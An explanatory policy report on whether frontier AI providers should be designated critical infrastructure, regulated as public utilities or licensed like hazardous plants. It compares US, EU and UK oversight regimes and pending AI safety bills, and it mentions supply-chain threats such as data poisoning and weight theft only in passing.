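# How AI models would be overseen if regulated like critical infrastructure

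## What do "critical infrastructure" and "public utility" mean in law?

A few companies run the largest AI models and sell access to them over the internet. Banks, hospitals, power companies and public bodies now use these models. Several policy groups argue that the law should treat the models, or the companies that run them (the providers), more like the electricity grid or the telephone network. Some of these groups want governments to designate AI as critical infrastructure, while others want it regulated as a public utility.

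Critical infrastructure and public utilities are treated very differently in American law, although the electricity grid is both. A critical infrastructure designation is a government's formal decision that a sector or company is so vital that its failure would seriously harm the country. In the United States, designation mostly entitles the owner to receive help. Utility regulation puts duties on the owner, who must serve all customers on fair terms and ask permission before stopping service. An AI provider might therefore need a regulator's consent to switch off a dangerous model if it were regulated as a utility, but not if it were only designated critical infrastructure.

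### Critical infrastructure

Under U.S. law, critical infrastructure means physical or virtual systems and assets "so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these (*Critical infrastructures protection*, 42 U.S.C. 5195c). Software can qualify because the definition covers virtual systems and assets. Congress wrote the definition in October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks.

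In the same section, Congress declared it national policy that disruptions be "rare, brief, geographically limited in effect, manageable" and as harmless as possible. This goal falls short of a reliability standard because Congress attached no number to it, named no company that has to meet it and set no penalty for missing it. Congress left the work to a partnership between government and business.

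Officials have struggled to apply such a broad definition. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security's (DHS) national database of critical assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, and the department's inspector general found petting zoos and water parks among them. Such a loose list would probably not have been tolerated if being on it had carried legal duties.

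In practice the president decides, sector by sector, which parts of the economy count as critical infrastructure. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) sets out the current list of 16 sectors, none of which is specific to AI. Each sector has at least one lead agency (officially a "Sector Risk Management Agency"). DHS leads eight alone: chemicals, commercial facilities, communications, critical manufacturing, dams, emergency services, information technology, and nuclear reactors, materials and waste. It shares transportation with the Department of Transportation, and government facilities with the General Services Administration. The Department of Energy leads energy, the Treasury finance, the Department of Defense the defence industry, and the Environmental Protection Agency water. The Department of Health and Human Services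 leads healthcare, and shares food and agriculture with the Department of Agriculture.

A lead agency acts mostly as a point of contact. It assesses risks to its sector, passes on intelligence, offers technical assistance and recommends protective measures. For companies, the practical benefits are information and higher priority for help. Johnson (2026), in *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, describes incident response, cybersecurity software and real-time threat intelligence, often free of charge, and notes that the label affects how agencies ration their limited resources. The White House memorandum also told the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that coordinates this work, to draw up an unpublished list of "Systemically Important Entities", organisations whose failure could do cascading damage across the country.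 Agencies use the list to decide whom to help first. Under a 2022 law, many companies in the designated sectors will be legally required to report serious cyber incidents once CISA makes its rule final.

The value of the help in late 2026 is hard to judge. In March 2025 DHS abolished the council under which companies and agencies had held confidential talks, and in July 2026 it proposed a replacement (Geller, 2026, *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*). CISA has meanwhile planned a yearlong review of its services as it rebuilds after staffing cuts (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*). The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) describes a fairly modest federal role of setting direction, sharing threat information, and stepping in when others can't handle a disruption.

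Designation as critical infrastructure does not by itself set an uptime target, give any agency the power to approve or reject product changes, or forbid a company to withdraw a product. Software developers already belong to a designated sector, information technology, and they regularly retire products without federal approval.

Companies in these sectors often do have binding duties, but those duties come from separate laws and regulators, and they can begin or end without any change to the designation. Pipelines, which the Congressional Research Service discusses, are one example. The Transportation Security Administration had legal power over pipeline security for years but chose to rely on voluntary standards. In 2021, after a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company disrupted petrol supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency issued binding directives that required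 operators to report cyber incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and hand over the results of risk assessments. Chemical plants had mandatory anti-terrorism standards until Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023. After that, CISA could only encourage them to keep their security measures in place, although chemicals are still a designated sector.

The 2024 memorandum did push agencies towards mandatory minimum requirements. But a president cannot create regulatory powers by memorandum, so the White House instructed agencies to use their existing authority and, where that fell short, prepare a request to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that supports designating AI as critical infrastructure, proposes a similar split in *The Invisible Backbone*. The president would designate the sector, and Congress would separately direct CISA to work with companies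 on enforceable security standards.

Other rules can still attach consequences to the label. Federal sentencing guidelines add punishment for hackers who disrupt critical infrastructure. In March 2020, CISA published advisory guidance on which workers counted as critical infrastructure staff, and some states gave it legal force by writing it into their pandemic closure rules. A designation of AI that imposed no duties at first could therefore matter a good deal later if Congress or a state placed a new duty on "critical infrastructure" companies in general.

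Other countries attach duties to the status itself. Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act covers 11 sectors and requires owners and operators to register assets, report cyber incidents and maintain a risk management programme that extends to suppliers and staff. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, see Britain and the European Union moving the same way. They also include the United States because, they say, the 2024 memorandum empowers lead agencies to enforce sector rules, but its text does not fully support that claim.

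### Public utilities

A public utility sells something that people can't reasonably do without, usually in a market where building a second network would make little sense. *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, 2025) describes utilities as essentially legal monopolies that operate under government oversight to keep service reliable and prices fair. Its historical example is the railways, which before regulation secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50% on its freight while farmers and small businesses paid full price. In the United States, state public utility commissions typically oversee utilities, and federal agencies handle interstate service.

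Utility law traditionally imposes four duties on a utility. One is to serve anyone in its territory who will pay and meets the ordinary conditions, even if it dislikes the customer's business.

A public utility must also not discriminate. It has to offer similar terms to customers in similar positions and justify any difference in terms, for instance by a difference in cost.

It must charge approved rates. In the classic method the commission works out how much revenue the company may collect in a year:

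allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × value of the plant after depreciation)

A company with $500 million in yearly costs and $2 billion of plant, allowed a 9% return on that plant, could collect $680 million a year and would set its prices to match. If an AI provider were regulated this way, the commission would have a say in whether it could charge customers for the cost of retraining a model.

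Last, a utility has a continuity duty, which is a legal duty to keep a service available or get permission before ending it. To end a service, the company applies to the regulator, which considers whether the public can do without it. Until the regulator agrees, the company must keep providing the service, even at a loss. The duty concerns only the lasting end of a service, so it does not apply when a gas company shuts a leaking main for an afternoon.

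People who call for utility regulation of digital services do not always want all four duties. Nie and colleagues ask state commissions to enforce price transparency, non-discrimination and interoperability (the ability to work with rival systems) on cloud companies, but do not ask for a rule against abandonment. A legislature could also impose only some of the duties on AI companies, so when a proposal uses the term "public utility", it is worth checking which duties its supporters have in mind.

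### Licensed hazardous plants

The law also has a third model, the licensed hazardous plant, which unlike the other two is rooted in the danger of the service itself. The standard example is the nuclear reactor. The operator needs a licence to run it, and the licence comes with safety conditions. If a required safety system stops working, the operator must take whatever remedial steps the licence permits or shut the reactor down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces these conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, many of them go back to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

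| | Purpose | Main duty | Who can stop the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure designation (US) | Protect vital systems from attack and failure | None from the designation itself | The owner, unless some other law forbids it |
| Utility regulation | Fair access to an essential service | Serve everyone on approved terms, and keep serving | The owner, with the regulator's permission |
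| Licensed hazardous plant | Prevent a dangerous accident | Run only while the safety conditions hold | The owner, who must stop if they fail, or the regulator by order |

A nuclear power station can fall under all three models. Its sector is on the critical infrastructure list, a state commission may control the rates of the company that owns it, and the nuclear regulator can order it to close. So designating AI as critical infrastructure would neither impose the other two models nor rule them out.

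### What a rule could reach

"The model" is a loose term for what a customer uses. A deployed AI service has several parts, and a provider can change most of them without changing the others.

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training produces and that determine how the model responds. A model version is one frozen set of weights that a provider releases under a name or date. Retraining produces new weights. It is hard to tell from the outside what has changed, because the same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out that this makes a degraded model hard to detect from how it functions.

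System instructions are text that the provider places ahead of each conversation to set the model's role and what it should refuse. A provider can rewrite them in minutes, without retraining the model. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that check requests and answers and block some of them. An alignment update, meaning a change intended to make a model's behaviour safer or closer to what its makers want, can be made to the weights, the instructions or the filters. A rule that covered only new weights would therefore miss a good share of these updates, but extending it to every change would include each edited sentence in the instructions.

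A model acts through tools, such as web search, a program that runs code, or access to someone's email or a company's software. The same weights are much more dangerous with some tools than with none. Attackers can also get in through the software around a model. In July 2025 someone inserted malicious instructions into the official release of Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant with 964,000 installations. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, only a syntax error kept the instructions from running.

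A bank or hospital that builds a service on a provider's model (a dependent operator) often adds its own instructions, filters and tools. A rule that applies only to the provider would not cover these additions.

Serving hardware is the chips and data centres the model runs on. It is the part most like traditional infrastructure, and availability, the share of time the service works, depends heavily on it. When Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, it put the services running there at risk without changing any model. Americans for Responsible Innovation includes data centres, chips, weights and delivery platforms in its definition of the AI sector, which makes sense for a plan aimed mainly at attackers. It does not single out system instructions or access terms.

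Access terms set who may use the model, for what, at what price and until when. Utility law has always mainly governed these terms. When Amazon suspended the social network Parler from its cloud in January 2021, the machines kept running but Parler lost the right to use them. Nie and colleagues cite this as the kind of decision a private company should not make alone. Withdrawing a model version can work in much the same way. The provider ends access for one customer or for everyone, but keeps the weights in storage and could put them back into service the next day.

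## Who wants AI treated this way, and does it qualify?

Supporters of a critical infrastructure designation mostly worry about attacks on AI systems, while supporters of utility regulation mostly worry about what providers might do to their customers. The two groups therefore rely on different evidence, and AI could qualify for one status but not the other.

### The case for designation

Americans for Responsible Innovation published the fullest case for designation in August 2026. The group argues that much of government and business now relies on models built by a handful of companies, so a flaw planted in one model can spread to everything built on it. An attacker could corrupt the training data, steal the weights, or collect enough of a model's answers for a rival to train a copy (distillation). Hostile states could also target the chips, power and cables. Most AI data centres have only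 short-term backup power, and losing one of the large transformers that supply their electricity could take a site offline for months. AI companies have good commercial reasons to protect their secrets, but the group doubts they can fend off a hostile state without the government's help.

The group defines the AI sector broadly, to include organisations, facilities, technologies and industries whose "primary purpose" is to develop, train, deploy or operate AI systems. This covers models, their weights and the systems for evaluating and aligning them, as well as data centres, the design and manufacture of AI chips, and the platforms that deliver models to customers. Other infrastructure counts if it is built specially for AI, so the sector would include a power plant on a data centre's campus but not a bank that relies on a model. Google is hard to classify because its AI data centres fit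 the definition, but the company as a whole arguably has other primary purposes.

Under the group's plan, the president would designate the sector in a national security memorandum and give it a lead agency. Jessica Maksimov, who co-wrote the proposal, told Johnson that CISA was the best choice because it already works across departments and leads eight other sectors. The lead agency would identify the AI companies whose failure would do the most damage, and intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they could with industry. The 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents would also cover AI companies. CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would classify AI systems by capability, use and potential for harm. The group also wants security baselines for data centres and federal grants for research on protecting AI infrastructure. Nearly all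 of these measures concern attacks from outside, and the recommendations include no rule for testing a retrained model or withdrawing an unsafe one.

### Do frontier models pass the federal test?

In the defence authorisation act for 2021, Congress told DHS to review the list of critical infrastructure sectors, and CISA responded with a four-part test for adding new ones. The test is only advice to the president. Americans for Responsible Innovation applies it to the whole AI sector, including chips and buildings, and concludes that AI passes. Considered on their own, frontier models, meaning the most capable ones at any given time, get a more mixed result.

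The first criterion is whether the proposed sector is coherent, with members that perform "common functions" for the country. Frontier models probably meet it. They do very different jobs for different customers, from writing code to summarising medical notes, but so does electricity. They are also supplied in similar ways, since a few companies train them on overlapping data and sell access to them over the internet. A sector that also included chip factories, which the critical manufacturing sector could already cover, would probably meet the criterion less clearly.

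Disruption must also be debilitating to security, the economy, public health or safety. Much of the group's evidence shows only that people use AI, not that they can't manage without it. In a 2024 survey, for instance, 64% of federal employees said they used AI applications daily or several times a week. Several other examples involve older, specialised systems. Banks have used AI to detect fraud for more than a decade, and energy companies have long run machine learning on data from grid sensors. Both practices could continue if every frontier model went offline.

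The group has better examples in military operations and software. The U.S. military has used AI tools on classified data for targeting in Iran, and 51% of professional developers in a 2025 survey used AI tools every day. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) argues that AI is becoming integral to American infrastructure faster than anyone can guard against the risks.

A model can also fail without going offline. NIST warns of an "algorithmic monoculture", in which many important decisions depend on the same model and can go wrong together. A hospital would notice an outage within minutes and could call in more staff, but it might not notice for weeks that a model had become slightly worse at reading scans. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites a review of 74 studies which found that human oversight deteriorated once an automated system had offered an answer. Frontier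 models therefore meet the second criterion more easily when the disruption comes from a corrupted model than from an outage. This complicates any continuity duty, because the natural response to a corrupted model is to switch it off.

The third criterion is whether existing rules already manage the sector's risks well enough. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) notes that state and sector-specific rules already hold many safety-critical AI systems to higher security standards. However, no federal agency is responsible for leading the response to an attack on a data centre. There is a similar gap in the oversight of models. A bank's supervisor can make the bank test its chatbot, but a flaw in the model's weights may affect banks, hospitals and power companies at once, and no sector's regulator is responsible for it. Frontier models therefore qualify on this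 criterion for now, though a federal law on AI safety could change that.

Finally, the sector must benefit from the coordination that designation brings, which is the weakest part of the case in late 2026. *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026) reports that CISA has lost roughly a third of its workforce under President Trump and has scaled back its help to infrastructure operators. In May, *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (Axios, 2026) reported plans to hire more than 300 people, although the president's budget proposed cutting as many as 766 jobs. The White House has also left CISA out of its new AI task force, and experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators. AI companies might still gain intelligence on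 foreign threats that they can't easily get elsewhere, but they probably wouldn't gain much more while CISA is so short of staff.

### What officials expect

Two former officials think the government will designate at least some AI as critical infrastructure. Bob Kolasky, a co-author of *Load-Bearing* who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, told Johnson that he expects the government eventually to designate companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, along with data centre operators. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, expects the designation to cover at least the frontier models, perhaps within an existing sector such as information technology.

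Hayden predicts that departments will fight over which of them would lead, since Commerce and the Treasury have taken larger roles in AI policy under Trump. Kolasky points out that the 16 existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function, so telling a seventeenth to work like the others would not settle much about how it should function.

The government may not need to create a new sector. Johnson reports that under ANCHOR-CI, the replacement for the council that DHS abolished, CISA's director can add individual companies to existing sectors. The director could therefore add an AI provider to the information technology sector without a presidential decision.

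CISA's leadership has been unenthusiastic about the idea of an AI sector. In GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*, the agency's acting director, Nick Andersen, describes data centres and communications networks as "probably critical" but AI itself as "generated and derived from" them. This is a weak argument, because banking is also derived from electricity and communications, and finance has been a designated sector for years.

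In September 2026 the Trump administration was discussing how to use AI in critical infrastructure, mainly for cyber defence. Starks (2026), in *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity*, reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, urged chief executives to monitor the AI agents operating in that infrastructure, ahead of a White House summit on regulatory guardrails for AI. If the administration succeeds, frontier models will more easily meet the "debilitating" criterion, whether or not anyone designates them as critical infrastructure.

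### Space, biotechnology and the limits of the label

Other industries have asked for sector status and failed to get it. In 2023 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission 2.0, a think tank that grew out of a body set up by Congress, recommended designating space systems as a sector. It argued that adversaries had already targeted them, other sectors depended on them, and they had unusual technical features. CISA suggested evaluating space and the bioeconomy, the part of the economy built on biotechnology. When the White House renewed the list in 2024, it added neither. Officials said that space was already part of "many different sectors", and that the bioeconomy's risks "were not unique enough to merit a new sector".

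Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that AI differs from both space and the bioeconomy. Federal agencies already regulated space systems, whereas none has comparable authority over AI, and threats such as poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel in other sectors. This argument is fairly strong against the bioeconomy precedent but weaker against the space one, because officials said space was spread across other sectors, and the group's own case depends on the same being true of AI. An administration could therefore refuse using almost the same wording as the 2024 explanation.

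The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, goes further and calls critical infrastructure policy "simply unfit" for any task of regulating AI. It argues that the policy has unclear boundaries and uneven commitment from agencies and industry, and that almost anything can count as critical. The federal asset database, which has included petting zoos, supports the point about boundaries. But Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the label mainly for coordination and looks to Congress for enforceable standards, so the objection damages its case less than the case of people who hope that designation alone would make models safer.

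One could also argue that the existing sectors are enough. Banks, hospitals and power companies already have lead agencies, which could treat AI providers like any other supplier, and ANCHOR-CI offers a place for the providers. This would be quicker than creating a new sector, but each agency would see only its own sector's share of a failure in a widely used model.

### The case for utility regulation

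The traditional test for utility regulation is natural monopoly, meaning that one company can supply the whole market more cheaply than two or more could. McNish (2026) traces the idea to the late 19th century, when economists wanted to explain why railways, telecommunications and electricity did not behave like competitive markets. Natural monopoly was still a common criterion in the 1990s for deciding whether an industry should stay regulated.

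AI models have the right sort of costs for it, since training is very expensive and each extra answer is cheap:

average cost per answer = (training cost ÷ number of answers) + cost of running the model for one answer

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce. A single company that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of two cents per answer. If two companies each train a model and split the same market, their average cost is three cents. On these figures, competition wastes a billion dollars on a second model, but it may also produce better models and lower prices, which this calculation leaves out.

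In 2023 Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek, who study the economics of AI, predicted that the market might settle on one or a few leading producers, and suggested that regulators might need to treat them like public utilities. The prediction has partly held up. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, gives market shares based on what customers spend on access to models. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023. In 2025 Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The market is very concentrated, with three companies holding 88%, but it isn't a monopoly, and the leader changed within two years.

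In 2024, law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman made the broader argument that concentration could lead to extractive prices, poor service, and discrimination by providers in favour of their own products. They recommended rules against such discrimination. Ramzanali and Rajan develop this into a neutrality rule like the one net neutrality advocates sought for broadband. A provider could offer tiers of service at different prices, but it could not unreasonably favour some customers over similar ones, or favour its own applications over a customer's.

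Their main example is Windsurf, a startup that sold a coding assistant built largely on Anthropic's Claude models. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy Windsurf. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to Claude models, and some of Windsurf's users left for competitors. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". His reason is a normal commercial one, but Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant, so it stood to gain if a rival lost users. The neutrality rule would have forbidden Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf's access.

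Ramzanali and Rajan include a draft statute, modelled partly on the Communications Act of 1934. It has no continuity duty, so a provider could withdraw a model version from everybody at once without discriminating against anyone. Withdrawing an unsafe version from only some customers could be a problem, because the draft lists uptime and "version availability" among the terms that must not differ unreasonably between similar customers. The draft has an exception for malicious activity and security incidents, but it is badly worded. It provides only that the law does not require providers to guard against these things, when it needs to make clear that the law does not forbid them to.

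Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, written by Matt Huber and Holly Buck in July 2025, starts from the dangers of AI and the threat to people's jobs. It cites OpenAI's own assessment that its models were close to helping novices make known biological threats. Huber and Buck suggest that the law could force large AI systems to offer "reasonable rates and access". That remedy fits the biological danger poorly, because cheaper access does nothing to stop someone who wants to make a biological weapon, and a duty to serve might make it harder to refuse that person. A utility commission could perhaps set safety conditions too, but it would need powers beyond regulating rates and access. The legal scholar Cohen similarly argues, in discussing generative AI and data, that the utility model deals well with access to infrastructure but addresses only some of the questions that infrastructure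 raises.

The comparison has spread well beyond the left. Sitaraman (2026) notes in *AI as a Public Utility* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, foresees a future where "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". But a company can sell a service by the meter without accepting a utility's legal duties.

### Could customers just switch?

The argument from natural monopoly looks weak if several providers compete, because a customer who dislikes one can go to another. Ramzanali and Rajan answer that the market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a few months after a major release. This is somewhat strained, since a provider that expects to lose its lead soon has a reason to keep its customers happy. They have a better answer in legal history. English courts have required innkeepers to serve travellers without discrimination since at least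 the 14th century, though inns were hardly natural monopolies. A traveller who arrives at night needs that particular inn, even if there is another ten miles away.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make the objection stronger. Ramzanali and Rajan acknowledge some evidence that open-weight models have been catching up with closed models, whose weights the provider keeps private. A provider has less room to raise prices when customers have a close alternative. Good open-weight models also weaken the case for designation, because losing a model is less likely to be debilitating if a decent substitute is free to download.

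But an equally capable substitute may be no use in an emergency if switching takes too long. A hospital that suddenly lost its model would need another one already installed or under contract, enough computing power to run it, and some evidence that it worked with the hospital's instructions and tools. If the largest provider failed, all its customers would be looking for spare capacity at the same time. A defence agency would probably also rule out DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen, two of the popular open-weight families that Ramzanali and Rajan list, because they are Chinese. And since the leading models learn from much of the same data, a replacement might share the fault that made the switch necessary.

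On balance, close substitutes weaken the case for price regulation more than the case for designation. Most customers could have switched to a substitute in the months it takes prices to adjust, but a sudden failure can do its damage in a day.

### What exactly would the law designate?

Anyone who accepts either case still has to decide what the status applies to. For utility law, Sitaraman asks which layers of AI need regulating and with which tools. Federal infrastructure policy offers no single model to copy because, as the Congressional Research Service observes, it combines asset-based and function-based approaches.

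An example shows why the choice matters. Suppose a provider tightens a filter one night, and by morning a hospital's prescribing tool refuses questions about opioid doses. The provider has not changed the model's weights, and every server is running.

Designating the company would cover this change, along with the provider's other decisions about security, training and access. Kolasky's forecast about OpenAI and Anthropic is of this kind, as is Representative Pramila Jayapal's plan to license AI companies, described in Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). But a company-wide status would also protect many things that don't need it, such as a birthday card generator. It would miss the hospital's own instructions and tools, and could miss an open-weight model, perhaps from a developer abroad, that the hospital downloaded and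 ran itself.

A model version is the easiest thing to define, since inspectors can test a fixed set of weights. But designating it would not help the hospital, because the weights have not changed. The designation would also go out of date with the next release. Worse, once officials had declared a version vital to the country, they might find it harder to agree that the provider should withdraw it.

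The service is closer to what the customer buys, a working combination of weights, instructions, filters and hardware. If the law designated the service, the refusals about opioids could count as a failure even though the system was online. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft takes roughly this approach, because it governs the terms on which providers sell access. Designating the service would miss the theft of a model's weights, which need not interrupt the service, and powerful models that a company uses internally but does not sell. It would also treat a student's essay and a prescription alike unless the rules distinguished between them.

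The last option is to designate only the uses on which a dependent operator relies. This fits CISA's recent direction. Andersen said the agency was moving away from whole sectors towards the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm, GovCIO Media reports. These might include health care databases. The hospital would then have to know that its prescribing tool depends on a model, and keep a weaker model, another provider or a manual process as a fallback. But it could not see or reverse the provider's new filter. A regulator inspecting hospitals one at a time might also miss that 400 of them had bought the same model.

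The American Security Project wants data centres designated as critical infrastructure, which would be an even narrower category. Protecting them would help against drones and power cuts, but it wouldn't have helped in the example, where the data centres kept working.

The most sensible approach is probably to start with the uses of AI whose failure would endanger people, then identify the services behind them. Officials could list those uses, require operators to name the service each one relies on, and put extra duties on any provider named repeatedly. The classification that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants from CISA and NIST could supply part of the list, since it would consider both a system's use and its potential for harm. The extra duties would apply only to the service the provider sells for those uses, so it could still retire its other products whenever it chose.

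## Who would write the rules, inspect and punish?

If AI providers had extra duties, someone would have to write the rules, check that providers follow them and punish those that don't. CISA, which Americans for Responsible Innovation would put in charge of an AI sector, has no general power to make rules for AI, inspect a provider or order it to withdraw a model. The bodies that oversee electricity, stockbroking and banking have much more power over the companies in those industries.

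### The electricity grid

American utilities wrote reliability standards for nearly 40 years before anyone had to follow them. In 1968, after a blackout in the Northeast, they founded the council that later became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). During those decades, a utility that ignored the standards faced disapproval from neighbouring utilities but no fine.

On 14 August 2003, a software fault silenced the control-room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and three of its high-voltage lines sagged into overgrown trees. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario, cutting power to about 50 million people. A joint American and Canadian task force found that companies had violated several of NERC's standards, and its first recommendation was to make the standards mandatory, with penalties. NERC had been asking Congress for this since the late 1990s.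 Congress agreed in the Energy Policy Act of 2005, and the first 83 mandatory standards took effect in June 2007.

Anyone can ask NERC for a new standard. If NERC takes up the request, it appoints a team of drafters, mostly engineers from the industry, then publishes their draft for comment and puts it to a vote. The voters belong to segments, such as transmission owners, generators and electricity customers, and the draft needs a two-thirds majority, weighted so that no segment can dominate. NERC's board then adopts the standard and sends it to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the government agency that regulates interstate electricity. FERC approves the standard or returns it. It must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise and can't rewrite the text, but it can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject.

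Approved standards bind the companies that run the main grid and cover everything from tree trimming to configuration changes on control-room computers. Six regional bodies check compliance, auditing the most important grid operators at least every three years, and companies also report their own violations. When a regional body finds a violation, it can propose a fine, which NERC reviews and files with FERC. The fine takes effect after 30 days unless FERC steps in. The legal maximum is more than $1.5 million per violation per day, though most fines are far smaller. In 2019 NERC filed a $10 million penalty for 127 violations of its security standards.

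The system can take more than a decade to produce a mandatory standard. Cold weather knocked out power plants in Texas in February 2011, and federal and NERC staff recommended that companies protect their equipment against freezing. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later, a worse storm cut power to more than four million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. The first mandatory cold-weather standards took effect in April 2023. FERC can make NERC move faster. After gunmen attacked a California substation, FERC gave NERC 90 days to write a physical security standard, and NERC met the deadline.

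In AI, this arrangement would probably work best for practices that change slowly, such as how a provider guards its model weights or keeps records. It would work badly for deciding whether a new model is dangerous, because the model could be obsolete before the drafters agreed on a test.

### A FINRA for AI

King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) reports that leading AI companies have proposed a version of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American stockbroking firms. It also reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has discussed the idea with industry.

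FINRA, a self-regulatory body, has strong powers over securities firms. Those that deal with the public must generally join it. It writes rules, examines its members, fines them and can expel them, which ends their business with the public. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of its rules and, unlike FERC, can amend them itself.

The FINRA approach fits AI awkwardly because there are so few companies to regulate. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms and can expel one without much effect on its budget or the market. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs. A body with five members would depend on each for a large share of its income, and expelling one would cut off all that company's customers, even if the fault lay in a single model version. The body would need a narrower power to suspend one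 version.

### Supervising the suppliers of banks

European financial regulators supervise some technology companies because banks depend on them. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, the EU's banking, insurance and securities authorities designate critical technology suppliers. According to Mondaq, the authorities considered each supplier's systemic importance, its role in supporting critical functions and how easily its customers could replace it.

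One of the three authorities then becomes the supplier's lead overseer. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. A supplier that withholds information faces a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer can't fine a supplier for rejecting a recommendation, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks suspend or end their use of the service. Those banks would lose access to the model, while everyone else could still use it.

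In Britain the Treasury designates "critical third parties", and the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority set and enforce the rules for them (HM Treasury, 2024). The first four designations, of Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. Compare the Cloud's *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider* reports that the regulators can require scenario tests, self-assessments and reviews by outside experts.

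Neither regime has designated a company that mainly develops AI models. The EU had designated 19 suppliers when the British list came out, according to Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system*. The list EU authorities published in November 2025 includes cloud, telecoms, data and consulting companies, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon all sell access to AI models through their clouds. British oversight covers only the "systemic services" a company provides to the financial sector, so it could cover a model sold this way if enough banks relied on that model.

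In January 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee said that the Treasury must designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that in July the committee welcomed the four designations and added that the government might need to consider specific AI firms as banks used more AI.

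These regimes start from the customers who would suffer if a service failed, which makes them a good way to find the providers that matter. But they don't protect hospitals, and they were designed mainly to keep services running. A banking regulator lacks the expertise to deal with a model that never goes offline but helps someone make a biological weapon.

### Who could block a model?

The American government has already held back AI models without a law defining when it may do so. In June 2026, the Trump administration in effect stopped Anthropic from freely deploying its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls this a "de facto" licensing scheme in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Pre-release testing was officially voluntary. According to King & Spalding, an executive order that month invited companies to submit models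 for cybersecurity review up to 30 days before release.

Three bills, none of which has passed, would create a legal basis for blocking AI models. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models.

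The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would test models against government standards before companies deployed them, even internally, and the Commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The secretary could also issue emergency orders to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

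Senator Mark Warner's package is much weaker on this point. Providers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The agency could then offer guidance, but the provider could ignore it. A provider that refused access would be fined at least $100,000 a day. At that minimum, a year of refusal would cost $36.5 million, which a large AI company could easily afford.

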